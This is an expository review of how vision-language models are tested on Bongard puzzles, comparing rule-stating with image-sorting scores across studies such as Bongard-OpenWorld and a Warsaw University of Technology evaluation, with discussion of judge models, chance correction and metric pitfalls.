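# Vision-language models on Bongard problems: stating the rule and sorting the images

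## Bongard problems and the ways of testing a model on them

A Bongard problem is a visual puzzle with two groups of images, usually six on the left and six on the right. Every image on the left has some property that no image on the right has, and the solver must find it. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, published a hundred of these puzzles, made up of small black-and-white drawings, in an appendix to his 1967 book on pattern recognition. He wanted to show how far the pattern-recognition methods of his day fell short of human vision. Douglas Hofstadter made the puzzles widely known in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In recent years researchers have used them, along with newer problems in the same format, to test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text.

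In the sixth problem of Bongard's collection (BP#6), the images on the left show triangles and those on the right show quadrangles (four-sided figures). Bongard's solution is a rule in words, with one half for each side, written "triangles | quadrangles". All hundred of his problems have solutions of this kind.

Other rules, such as "fewer than four corners | four corners", would separate the same twelve images. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, therefore treat each puzzle as an act of communication, in which Bongard chose the images to convey one particular concept and the solver has to work out which. Removing a single image can obscure the concept. In BP#21 every left-hand image contains a small figure, and in one of them all the figures are small. Without that image, a solver might reasonably conclude that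 a large figure is also required. Testers use the designer's rule, the one the puzzle's author had in mind, as the answer key.

Machine-learning researchers have mostly stopped requiring the solver to state the rule in words. A hundred problems are far too few to train a neural network on, so *Bongard-LOGO* (Nie, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used a drawing program to generate 12,000 new ones. The solver sees six images that fit a concept and six that violate it, then judges whether a test image fits. *Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) kept this format but used photographs of people doing things with objects. If the left-hand photographs show people riding bicycles, the right-hand ones show people doing something else with a bicycle, so the solver can't tell the two sides apart just by recognising the bicycle.

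Nie and colleagues chose this form of the task because it needs the least manual specification and, they thought, would probably lead to more general methods. A program can also mark the answer, since the test image belongs on one side or the other. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025) observe in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* that deep-learning work on Bongard problems has typically not asked for the rule in words. Vision-language models can give an answer in either form, and researchers now test them in at least five ways.

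### Five tests on one problem

Bongard's own task is to state the rule. The model gets all twelve images of BP#6 and writes in free text what separates the two groups. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2025) prompted the model to describe each drawing and then give one rule for each group, neither of which may hold for any drawing in the other group. To succeed, a model has to see the figures well enough to tell three sides from four, pick that property out from everything else that varies, and put it into words. It does not have to apply the rule to an image. A right answer also doesn't prove that the model found the rule by looking, because Wüst and colleagues took their answer key from a public website and acknowledge that the problems may be in the models' training data.

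In a sorting test, the tester holds back one triangle and one quadrangle, shows the model the other ten images in their groups, and asks it to place the missing two rather than state the rule. Małkiński and colleagues hold back the sixth image of each side and count a problem as solved only if the model places both correctly. The model has to pick up something that the triangles share and the quadrangles lack, but its answer doesn't show what that is. Counting corners would work, but so might comparing the white space around the figures, if the quadrangles happened to be larger. Małkiński and colleagues warn that tests of this kind cannot fully show whether a model grasped the concept or relied on surface similarity.

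When a model is tested on applying a given rule, the tester supplies "triangle" and "quadrangle", and the model decides which description fits each image. Failure suggests trouble with perception or with the words themselves, because the model doesn't have to discover the rule. Wüst and colleagues show the model one image at a time. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, supply the rule along with five labelled images from each side, then have the model classify the remaining pair. A model could do well on their version without using the rule, by comparing the new images with the labelled ones.

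In the rule-choosing test, the model sees the whole problem and picks the designer's rule from a list. Wüst and colleagues use lists of 100 and of 10 rule pairs; Małkiński and colleagues use 2, 4, 8 and 16. With a short list, a model can find the answer largely by elimination. If the alternatives to "triangles | quadrangles" are "outline figures | solid figures" and "large figures | small figures", a model that spots triangles on the left can choose correctly without comparing the two groups. A long list may contain duplicates. Langenfeld and colleagues mention that triangles against four-sided figures is the solution to several of Bongard's hundred problems, so a list of all hundred solutions may hold more than one entry that fits BP#6. Unless the tester has dealt with the duplicates, a model can be marked wrong for picking a true rule listed under another problem's number. Whatever the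 length of the list, the test doesn't show whether the model could have come up with the rule unaided.

In the verification task, the model is given one proposed rule and answers yes or no to whether it fits the problem. Małkiński and colleagues run this twice for each problem, once with the designer's rule and once with the rule from the problem twenty places later, so BP#6 is also tested with the rule from BP#26. Rejecting a rule is easier than accepting it, since one mismatched image is enough to reject it, while accepting it properly requires checking all twelve. A model that always answers yes will also get a perfect score on the true rules. Pixtral 12B, a small open model, came close to always answering yes. On Bongard's problems, it accepted 92 of 100 true rules and rejected only 27 of 100 false ones.

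### Scoring answers in free text

A program can mark four of these five tests. A stated rule needs a reader.

People can mark the rules a model states, but they disagree more than one might expect for such simple puzzles. Langenfeld and colleagues had two raters mark every rule and counted a rule as correct only if both accepted it. The raters split on ten of the hundred rules from the best system. One of these was for BP#6, where the system had described the shape as a triangle, or as something with a triangular element that has a vertex pointing up or down. One rater accepted this and the other rejected it. Both decisions are defensible, because the rule includes the right concept but also a clause that some quadrangles might satisfy. In the study by Małkiński and colleagues, two people marked the answers of human participants and agreed on 94.5% of them before discussing the rest.

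Marking by hand also takes too long. Małkiński and colleagues ran eight models with seven prompting strategies on 360 problems, producing more than 20,000 answers. They used judge models instead, which are language models that receive the designer's rule and the stated rule and decide whether the two mean the same. Wüst and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge, with five worked examples in its instructions, and found that it agreed with two human experts on 91% of 696 answers. The two raters in Langenfeld and colleagues' study agreed with each other about as often, though on a different set of answers.

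How strict a judge model is depends heavily on its instructions. Małkiński and colleagues found their first prompt too generous. When they demanded strict compliance with the key, two of their four judges accepted nothing at all. When they replaced "strictly" with "logically", too many wrong answers got through again. They settled on "strictly logically", two worked examples, and a vote in which an answer counts if at least two of the four judges accept it. The vote matched their own marking on 99 of 100 answers from one run of GPT-4o. I would be a little wary of that figure if

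 it stood alone, because the team hand-checked only the answers that at least one judge had accepted, and took the rest to be wrong. A correct rule that all four judges missed would not show up.

Rules that are true but differ from the designer's are harder to grade. The judge prompt used by Wüst and colleagues includes an example in which the key is "circle | triangle" and the model's answer, "circle | non-circle", is marked incorrect. By that standard, "triangle | not a triangle" would fail BP#6. But when a system that Langenfeld and colleagues built on GPT-4o answered BP#6 with "Contains a triangle", both of their raters accepted it, because their task calls for a single rule rather than a pair. Nearly the same answer to the same puzzle can therefore be marked wrong in one study and right in the other. Wüst and colleagues concede that their judge may reject technically correct rules, but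 argue that holding answers to the key respects what Bongard was trying to convey.

Text-overlap metrics take less computation than judge models. They score an answer by the words it shares with the key; METEOR, a metric from machine translation, also gives credit for shared stems and synonyms. These scores can be very misleading for rules this short. If the key is "triangles | quadrangles", the correct answer "three-sided figures | four-sided figures" shares no words with it, while the reversed answer "quadrangles | triangles" shares all of them. Małkiński and colleagues prefer judge models for roughly this reason, since text metrics measure general similarity and a judge model assesses whether the answer is correct.

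### Chance levels and the correction for guessing

The five tests differ widely in what a model would earn by guessing.

| Test | Format | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | Free text | Close to 0 |
| Sorting | One image, two sides | 50% |
| Sorting | Two images, one per side, both must be right | 50% |
| Applying a given rule | Each image counts separately | 50% |
| Applying a given rule | All twelve images must be right | About 0.02% (1 in 4,096) |
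| Choosing a rule | 2, 10, 16 or 100 options | 50%, 10%, 6.25% or 1% |
| Verifying a rule | Yes or no, with equal numbers of true and false rules | 50% |

The 50% chance level for two images assumes that the model puts one on each side, which leaves only two arrangements. If the model places each image independently, the chance level is 25%. Małkiński and colleagues evidently use the 50% figure, because they describe every model as below random guessing on their own set of 60 photographic problems. The best model sorted 26 correctly, which is below the 30 expected at 50% but well above the 15 expected at 25%.

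Scores also depend on how strictly correct answers are counted. In Langenfeld and colleagues' test of applying a given rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 83.5% of images correctly. If its errors fell at random, it would get all twelve images of a problem right only about 11% of the time (0.835 to the twelfth power). Errors probably cluster in the hard problems, so the true share would be higher. Still, Wüst and colleagues require all twelve to be correct, so their scores will be far lower for the same skill.

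The usual correction for guessing puts different formats on one scale. Suppose a model has the answer to a share $k$ of the problems and guesses on the rest, with chance level $c$. Its expected score is $p = k + (1 - k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}.$$

With this correction, guessing earns 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Małkiński and colleagues had InternVL2-8B, another small open model, choose rules for Bongard's problems. It scored 61% with two options and 16% with sixteen. The corrected scores are 22% and 10%, so most of the drop came from the lower chance of guessing correctly among sixteen options. The correction also increases the uncertainty. With a hundred problems, 61% has a standard error of about 5 points and the corrected 22% has one of about 10, so even the remaining difference could be noise. Pixtral's verifying scores of 92% and 27% average 59.5%,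 which becomes 19% after correction.

The formula assumes that a model either has the answer or guesses at random, which isn't true of a model that can rule out half the options. It also gives negative results for scores below chance. Pixtral's 26 of 60 becomes −13%, and LLaVA-1.6, which sorted none of the 60, gets −100%. The −100% can't sensibly be read as a measure of knowledge, and Małkiński and colleagues attribute that model's poor sorting of photographs mainly to malformed output. Comparing sorting with stating still requires some correction, because a model that sorts half the problems correctly and states no rules may have found no rules in either test.

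### Why the difference matters

Models sort correctly far more often than they state the designer's rule, but a correct sort doesn't show how the model classified the images. Depeweg and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a simple classifier, to the twelve images of BP#71, where each left-hand drawing has a figure inside a figure inside a figure. The tree separated the two sides perfectly using small accidental differences in perimeter, but it had learned nothing about nesting. A stated rule, such as "triangles | quadrangles", is a candidate explanation, and anyone can check whether the model's placements follow it. Langenfeld and colleagues point out that a model might claim to separate spirals from non-spirals but rely on some other cue, so a further test is needed to show whether the rule is a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what actually determined the answer.

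## Bongard-OpenWorld (2023): sorting photographs and describing what they share

Comparing the rule a model states with the way it sorts images requires both tests on the same problems. In *Bongard-OpenWorld* (2023), Wu, Ma and colleagues ran both on photographs. They presented the paper in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The body of the paper covers sorting, and a short appendix covers stating the rule.

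Bongard-OpenWorld addresses a limit of Bongard-HOI, whose 242 concepts all involve a person doing something with an object. Each of the 1,010 problems in Bongard-OpenWorld has its own concept, and the concepts follow no fixed pattern. They include "rusty bolts", "boats docked at the pier" and "a man without beard".

### Building a problem from a caption

Most of the concepts come from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned images from the web. Wu and colleagues reduced each caption to its meaningful words, then counted runs of two to five words within batches of 300 and kept the three most common from each batch. Counting over the whole collection would have favoured a few stock phrases. Annotators supplied the other 26.6% of the concepts, which require knowledge that writing captions seldom requires. For instance, "Felidae animals" covers cats, lions and pumas.

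For each concept, ChatGPT then wrote ten sentences that included the whole concept plus an irrelevant detail, and ten that left out one word of the concept. For a flying bird, the first batch might include a bird flying over a river, and the second a bird on a branch or an aeroplane over mountains. Annotators picked sentences from both batches, searched the web for matching photographs, and put together six positive and six negative images.

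Because of the near-miss negatives, a solver needs the whole concept to separate the two groups. In the problem for "rubber kayak in the water", for example, some negatives show a rubber kayak and others show a boat in the water. The negatives have nothing in common except that they lack the concept, so the rule describes only the positives, unlike Bongard's "triangles | quadrangles", which describes both groups.

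Each problem also has two query images, one positive and one negative, which Wu and colleagues deliberately made hard. They ran the candidate images through CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that similar images get similar numbers. They chose the candidate whose embedding was farthest from the average of the positive images as the positive query, and chose the negative query in a similar way. A final manual check removed faulty images, but some remained. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) documents a problem about carved Buddha statues in which the positive query shows Hindu deities, so a solver who applied the designer's rule correctly would be marked wrong.

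The dataset has 610 problems for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The test set has 400 queries, two per problem. For each query, the solver decides whether the concept is present, so chance accuracy is 50%.

### What plain similarity scores

Wu and colleagues tried a baseline that needs no training and places each query with the group it resembles more on average. It got 10.5% right with CLIP embeddings and 15.0% with embeddings from DINO, a model that was not used to choose the queries. Both scores are far below chance because the selection step picked queries that look unlike their own group.

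This shows that surface resemblance won't solve the test, but it also leaves a shortcut in the opposite direction, which the paper does not discuss. On a two-way choice, a program that always placed the query with the group it resembles *less* would score 89.5%, almost the human figure of 91%, without identifying any concept. An off-the-shelf model would not be expected to sort this way, but a learner trained on 610 problems built by the same procedure might learn to. None of the learners in the paper scored close to 89.5%, so they probably didn't, but a very high score from a system trained on this dataset would need to be checked for this shortcut.

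### Few-shot learners on pretrained features

The first systems Wu and colleagues tested sort the photographs without using language. An image encoder turns each photograph into a set of features, and a small learner uses the features of the twelve labelled images to predict the label of the query. ProtoNet, one of four such learners, averages the features on each side and picks the side whose average is nearer to the query. SNAIL treats the labelled images as a sequence and uses attention, the mechanism inside transformers, to draw on the ones relevant to the query. The team trained the learner and encoder together on the 610 training problems.

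Scores depended heavily on the encoder's pretraining. SNAIL scored 49.8% with an encoder that had no pretraining, 58.5% with one pretrained on the thousand-category version of ImageNet, and 60.5% with one pretrained on the full ImageNet set. It reached 61.3% with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion image-text pairs.

The paper's best result, 64.0%, needed one more ingredient. Wu and colleagues connected the encoder to the text-writing part of BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, and trained it to write out the concept as well as sort. The training loss was

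$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bongard}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the captioning task. So the best sorter had practised putting rules into words, which would be interesting if the gain were solid. It amounts to about 11 more correct queries out of 400, and a score of this size has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The same addition moved ProtoNet from 58.3% to 58.5% and lowered a third learner, MetaOptNet, from 58.0% to 57.5%. Wu and colleagues did not score the concepts that SNAIL's captioning part wrote, so nobody can compare them with its sorting.

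Richer pretraining helped much more on the older dataset, *Bongard-HOI*. Switching ProtoNet from ImageNet to OpenCLIP features raised its score there from 58.3% to 71.3%, but only from 56.0% to 58.3% on Bongard-OpenWorld. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to Bongard-OpenWorld's open-ended concepts, since CLIP's training data presumably covered all of the fixed set of actions in *Bongard-HOI*. That may be right, but they had also used CLIP to pick the hardest queries, which puts CLIP-like features at a particular disadvantage.

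### Captions passed to a language model

The second approach splits captioning and reasoning between two models. BLIP-2 or its successor InstructBLIP writes a caption for every image. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then receives only the captions, six from positive images, six from negative images and one from the query. It labels the query "positive" or "negative" and writes a sentence describing what the positive captions have in common.

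| System | Trained on the dataset | Sorting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNAIL, OpenCLIP features, captioning task | Yes | 64.0% |
| GPT-4, InstructBLIP captions | No | 63.8% |
| ChatGPT after fine-tuning, BLIP-2 captions | Yes | 63.3% |
| GPT-4, BLIP-2 captions | No | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, BLIP-2 captions | No | 58.8% |
| Captions plus logical operations | No | 55.5% |
| GPT-4V, looking at the images | No | 54.0% |
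| ChatGPT, InstructBLIP captions | No | 51.4% |
| ChatGPT, questioning the captioner | No | 49.3% |
| OpenFlamingo and Otter, looking at the images | No | 49.3% |
| Human participants | No | 91.0% |

SNAIL leads GPT-4 by less than one query in 400. Wu and colleagues write that SNAIL beats GPT-4 on every measure. That is true with BLIP-2 captions, but with InstructBLIP captions GPT-4 leads on problems with short concepts, 67.3% to 66.1%. The correction for guessing lowers SNAIL's score from 64% to 28%, GPT-4V's from 54% to 8%, and the human score to 82%.

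The pipeline's weak point is that the captioner describes each image before the concept is known. In one problem the concept was a tree or branch covered in snow. BLIP-2 described the query as a picture of a cardinal and left out the snowy branches behind the bird, so GPT-4 put the query in the wrong group even though it had worked out the right concept from the other captions. In another example, GPT-4V, OpenAI's model that takes images directly, also named the shared concept correctly but misread the query. These cases reverse the usual gap between stating the rule and sorting the images, since a model can have the right rule and still sort wrongly when it fails to recognize that the rule holds for an image.

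Wu and colleagues tried to fix the captions by having the language model ask the captioner questions. In one example they show, GPT-4 recovers the missing details this way and answers correctly. But ChatGPT scored 49.3% with this method over the whole test set, so the example isn't typical. Using InstructBLIP's longer captions raised GPT-4's score by about two points but lowered ChatGPT's by more than seven, perhaps because the weaker model couldn't pick out the useful details.

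The researchers also tried a method based on explicit logic. GPT-4 extracted concept words from the captions. A program then checked the images again for words the captions had missed, and kept the words that applied to at least four of the six positive images. A query image counted as positive if all the remaining words applied to it. The method seldom recovered the true concept, and it kept many irrelevant words.

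Using BLIP-2's captions, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each sorted the photographs better than any vision-language model given the photographs themselves. Today one would expect the reverse. OpenFlamingo and Otter, two open models, scored at chance. GPT-4V received each problem as a single picture, with the positives in the top row, the negatives below them and one query at the bottom, and scored 54%. Wu and colleagues concluded that models in autumn 2023 could not yet reason well over many images at once.

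### How the scores have aged

That conclusion didn't last long. Małkiński and colleagues report that in 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted 96% of a sample of 100 of these problems, though they caution that the two studies used different ranges of test problems. Their test also shows both queries at once, so a model can compare them, while Wu and colleagues' test shows one at a time. This difference can hardly account for a rise from 54% to 96%. In *Bongard-RWR+*, Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) class the dataset's concepts as coarse-grained, meaning that a model can identify them from the general content of a photograph. Other researchers, including Vaishnav and Tammet (2025) in *Cognitive Paradigms for Evaluating VLMs on Visual Reasoning Task*, use the dataset to compare prompting methods.

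The 2023 test is now hard to repeat exactly because many of the photographs have disappeared from the web. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought*, could retrieve all fourteen images for only 44 of the 200 test problems. On those, GPT-4.1 sorted 72.7% of 88 queries correctly when it saw the twelve examples as earlier turns of a conversation, and 46.6% when it saw no examples. With so few queries, the 72.7% has a standard error of nearly 5 points. GPT-4V's published score, which Huang and colleagues use for comparison, is 54%, but they mistakenly give it as 64%, which is SNAIL's score.

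### Scoring the concepts by shared words

In the appendix, Wu and colleagues compared each sentence that the language models wrote about the positive images with the designer's concept, using standard measures from translation and image captioning. These included METEOR; BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of the sentence's words that also occur in the designer's concept; and CIDEr, which counts shared phrases and gives rare ones more weight.

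| System | Sorting accuracy | BLEU-1 | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, BLIP-2 captions | 58.8% | 0.186 | 0.154 | 0.781 |
| ChatGPT after fine-tuning, BLIP-2 captions | 63.3% | 0.441 | 0.222 | 1.714 |
| ChatGPT, InstructBLIP captions | 51.4% | 0.111 | 0.135 | 0.198 |
| GPT-4, BLIP-2 captions | 61.6% | 0.310 | 0.207 | 1.351 |
| GPT-4, InstructBLIP captions | 63.8% | 0.136 | 0.154 | 0.256 |
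| GPT-4V, looking at the images | 54.0% | 0.190 | 0.111 | 0.527 |

The highest scores came from a version of ChatGPT that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for five passes over the training problems, with BLIP-2's captions as input and the designers' concepts as the target. Małkiński and colleagues describe BLIP-2 as the fine-tuned part, but Wu and colleagues state explicitly that they fine-tuned ChatGPT.

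None of these numbers measures how often a model got the rule right. In one problem, every positive image shows a "person riding bicycle" and the negatives show people pushing or carrying one. The answer "person pushing bicycle" is wrong and describes some of the negatives, but its BLEU-1 would be 0.67 because two of its three words are in the key. The answer "all of the pictures show a person riding a bicycle" states the rule exactly, but it would score 0.30 because only three of its ten words are in the key. Near-miss negatives make this worse because they differ from the concept by about one word, so an answer that confuses the two groups will still share most of its words with the key.

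Fine-tuned ChatGPT could therefore have scored 0.441 with almost any proportion of correct rules. Its answers could all have been wrong by one word, or all right but somewhat wordy. Fine-tuning also taught the model how the designers phrase their concepts, and a shorter sentence closer to the answer key's wording raises the score whether or not the model has become better at finding the rule.

This badly obscures the comparison with sorting, as GPT-4's results show. When Wu and colleagues replaced BLIP-2's captions with InstructBLIP's longer ones, GPT-4 sorted slightly better, but its CIDEr score fell by about four-fifths. GPT-4 may have found the right concept less often and sorted by something else, or it may have found the concept just as often and written longer sentences about it after reading longer captions. Finding out would require reading the answers, and Wu and colleagues published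 only a few of them. Their paper reports how often each of these systems sorted correctly but not how often it stated the correct rule, so the size of the gap between stating and sorting in 2023 is unknown.

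## The Warsaw study: the same problems stated and sorted

Małkiński and colleagues, at Warsaw University of Technology, gave eight models both tasks, stating the rule and sorting the images, on the same problems. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they had every stated rule marked right or wrong.

Małkiński and colleagues released the first version of the study in November 2024, and it tests eight models from that time. Four are proprietary: GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The other four are small open models: InternVL2-8B, LLaVA-1.6, Phi-3.5-Vision and Pixtral 12B.

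The team took problems from four datasets: Bongard's hundred drawn problems (called the classic problems below), a hundred each from Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld, and sixty from Bongard-RWR, a new set the team built to show Bongard's abstract rules in photographs.

### Asking for the rule

The team began every request for a rule with the same introduction. They explained that one rule must fit all the left-hand images and none of the right-hand ones, and that a second rule must do the reverse. They asked for a simple, concise answer and gave two examples, one of which was small shapes on the left and big ones on the right. They then tried three main strategies.

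With the Direct prompt, the model gets one picture of the whole problem and has to state the difference between the two sides. With the Descriptive prompt, it first describes each of the twelve images in a separate conversation, so that no description can draw on another. It then has to state the difference from the twelve descriptions, without seeing the images again. With the Contrastive prompt, the model compares the first left-hand image with the first right-hand one, the second with the second, and so on, then answers from the six written comparisons.

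Four variants bring the total to seven. Two are iterative and stay in one conversation, so the model can refine its idea after each image or pair. The other two add the picture of the whole problem at the final step.

The four proprietary models also judged each stated rule by vote. On drawings, the vote had 99% agreement with the team's own marking. On photographs, the team checked only 20 answers, all from GPT-4o on Bongard-OpenWorld problems outside the main experiment, and agreed with the vote on 18. With so small a sample, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

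The team and the vote disagreed on two of GPT-4o's answers. For "underground tunnels beneath the city", GPT-4o answered that the left-hand scenes were primarily indoors or underground and the right-hand ones primarily outdoors. The team accepted this answer, but the vote went against it. For "a woman wearing a white wedding dress", GPT-4o named white wedding dresses on the left but added that the women on the right wore colours other than white. The vote went in favour of this answer, but the team rejected it because one woman on the right wears a white suit.

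So a model can lose the point through a false detail about the right-hand side, even when it has found the concept on the left. This matters more for Bongard-OpenWorld than for the drawings, since its negative images have nothing in common to describe. It probably lowers the stating scores somewhat, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the gap between stating and sorting. On Bongard-OpenWorld, Claude's Direct score was 10 out of 100, and it sorted 96. If the judges had wrongly rejected ten of its rules, its Direct score would still have been only 20.

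### Asking for a sort

In the sorting test, the model gets two unlabelled images in random order, one from each side, and is told that they belong to different sides. The photographic problems come with extra test images, so the model sees all twelve labelled photographs plus the two new ones.

For each test image, the model must fill in three fields in order: an explanation, a concept, and the answer, LEFT or RIGHT. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, the explanation is that the image shows a small shape like all those on the left, and the concept is "small vs big". A model that follows the format therefore writes down a rule for the problem just before it sorts the image.

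Małkiński and colleagues scored only the sides and report no marks for the explanations or the concepts, although their judges could have compared each concept with the designer's rule, like any other stated rule. Those marks would have been useful because the responses would have contained a rule and a placement from the same model, on the same problem, in the same run. We can't tell from the published scores how often Claude wrote the designer's rule in the concept field. If it did so 90 times out of 100, then most of its trouble stating rules came from the Direct prompt. If it wrote something else and still sorted correctly, there would be much stronger evidence of a real gap between stating the rule and sorting the images.

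### Ten stated, ninety-six sorted

The table gives the number of problems out of 100, with the rule stated under the Direct prompt first and the number sorted second.

| Model | Classic problems | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 / 72 | 35 / 99 | 40 / 94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 / 56 | 22 / 92 | 21 / 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 / 69 | 23 / 95 | 13 / 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 / 75 | 5 / 99 | 10 / 96 |

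On all three datasets, all four models sorted the images correctly far more often than they stated the rule. The largest difference was Claude's on Bongard-HOI, where it placed both photographs correctly in 99 problems and stated the rule in 5.

The two scores also rank the models differently. On Bongard-OpenWorld, Claude and Gemini sorted the most problems but stated the rule for the fewest. The sorting scores are too close to the ceiling for a difference of two problems to matter, but the stating scores range from 10 to 40 among models that sort about equally well. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude under the Direct prompt is therefore not due to a difference in their ability to tell which photograph belongs where.

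Pixtral, the strongest of the open models, follows the same pattern on photographs, with 33 stated and 87 sorted on Bongard-OpenWorld. LLaVA-1.6 shows the reverse, with 12 stated and 2 sorted. This is weak evidence about its grasp of the problems, since its sorting answers mostly failed because they weren't in the required format.

The stating scores depend heavily on the prompt. These are the results on Bongard-OpenWorld for all seven strategies:

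| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40 | 21 | 13 | 10 |
| Descriptive | 46 | 57 | 32 | 53 |
| Descriptive, iterative | 31 | 24 | 6 | 13 |
| Descriptive, with whole picture | 52 | 52 | 25 | 46 |
| Contrastive | 19 | 12 | 11 | 21 |
| Contrastive, iterative | 25 | 21 | 8 | 34 |
| Contrastive, with whole picture | 35 | 25 | 17 | 22 |

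Claude stated 10 rules under the Direct prompt, when it looked at the whole problem, and five times as many when it worked from its own written descriptions. The Direct score therefore underestimates how many of these rules it could put into words. Model size doesn't explain the Direct scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash stated 31 rules, while the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 13.

Every proprietary model did worse with the Contrastive prompt than with the Descriptive one on every dataset, although people often solve such puzzles by comparing images across the two sides. Małkiński and colleagues suggest that the Descriptive prompt does well because it resembles training, in which models mostly learn to caption single images.

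Eight models attempted each of the 100 Bongard-OpenWorld problems with seven different prompts, and 93 were solved in at least one of the 56 attempts. Nearly all of the designers' rules could therefore be stated in a form the judges would accept. But this count overstates the models' success, because the judges had 56 chances per problem to accept a wrong rule.

### How many problems a model sorted without stating the rule

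The totals of 96 and 10 don't show which problems are involved, and Małkiński and colleagues do not report the overlap. But the totals limit how large or small the overlap can be. The following calculation is not in their paper.

Suppose a model sorts $S$ of $N$ problems and states the rule for $T$ of them. Let $D$ be the number that it sorted but whose rule it did not state. At most $T$ of the sorted problems can be ones it also stated, so $D$ is at least $S - T$. And $D$ can't exceed either the number sorted or the number not stated. So

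$$S - T \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min(S,\; N - T).$$

For Claude on Bongard-OpenWorld with the Direct prompt, $D$ is between 86 and 90. The lower bound assumes that Claude also sorted every problem whose rule it stated, so on at least 86 problems it placed both photographs correctly without giving the designer's rule. With the Descriptive prompt, where Claude stated 53 rules, $D$ is between 43 and 47. For GPT-4o, $D$ is between 54 and 60 with the Direct prompt and between 48 and 54 with the Descriptive prompt.

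The ranges are narrow because the sorting scores are high. They are much wider on the classic problems, where Claude sorted the images for 75 problems and stated the rule for 13, so $D$ could be anything from 62 to 75.

The fairest comparison probably uses the Descriptive prompt, which leaves a gap of at least 43 problems out of 100 for Claude, about half the gap with the Direct prompt. It would be a mistake to choose the Direct score because it makes the contrast starker. It would also be a mistake to treat the Descriptive score as the highest possible, since another prompt might raise it.

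Some correct sorts are lucky guesses, and the limits above include them. This makes little difference on Bongard-OpenWorld, where the chance level is 50% and correcting for guessing lowers Claude's 96% only to 92%.

### Guessing on the classic problems

Correcting for chance makes a large difference on the drawings. Małkiński and colleagues plot a random baseline next to the sorting scores but do not correct for it, so the corrected column is again calculated from their totals. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives each model's best score across the seven prompts.

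| Model | Sorted | Sorted, corrected | Stated, Direct | Stated, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 | 44 | 17 | 22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 | 38 | 7 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 50 | 13 | 22 |

Corrected for guessing, Claude's sorting score of 75% becomes (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 50%. The gap between sorting and stating then shrinks from 62 points to 37 with the Direct prompt, and is 28 points with the best prompt. The corrected score has a standard error of almost 9 points, so Claude's gap is unlikely to be noise. Gemini's gap is less certain, at 17 points with its best prompt.

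After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo did no better at sorting the images than at stating the rules. Its corrected sorting score was 12%, and it stated 15% of the rules with the Descriptive prompt. Using the best of seven prompts slightly favours stating, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. But even compared with its stating score under the Direct prompt, its corrected sorting score was only 6 points higher, with a standard error of 10.

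All of this assumes that the models put one image on each side, as instructed. If GPT-4 Turbo placed the two images independently, the chance level was 25%, and its score of 56 becomes 41% when corrected for guessing.

### Accepting and rejecting a proposed rule

In the verification test, the model only has to accept or reject a rule it is given. The next table shows how many of 100 true rules each model accepted and how many of 100 false ones it rejected. Because half the rules are true, the score corrected for guessing is simply the share of true rules accepted minus the share of false rules accepted.

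| Model | Classic: accepted / rejected | Classic, corrected | OpenWorld: accepted / rejected | OpenWorld, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 / 79 | 66% | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48 / 89 | 37% | 52 / 100 | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78 / 70 | 48% | 59 / 98 | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 / 74 | 58% | 37 / 99 | 36% |
| Pixtral 12B | 92 / 27 | 19% | 99 / 29 | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 70 / 24 | −6% | 72 / 44 | 16% |

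Pixtral accepted 99 of the true Bongard-OpenWorld rules and 71 of the false ones. Małkiński and colleagues call the first result outstanding, but suggest that it may come from a bias towards agreeing. LLaVA-1.6 has the same bias on the drawings, where it accepted false rules slightly more often than true ones. If tested on true rules alone, both models would seem to understand most of the problems.

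Claude's errors on Bongard-OpenWorld were mostly the opposite kind. It rejected 99 of the false rules, but also 63 of the true ones. Its corrected score is only 8 points above Pixtral's, although Pixtral accepted nearly every rule and Claude accepted very few. The false rules were easy to reject because each came from a different problem. For example, "boats docked at the pier" was paired with photographs of rusty bolts.

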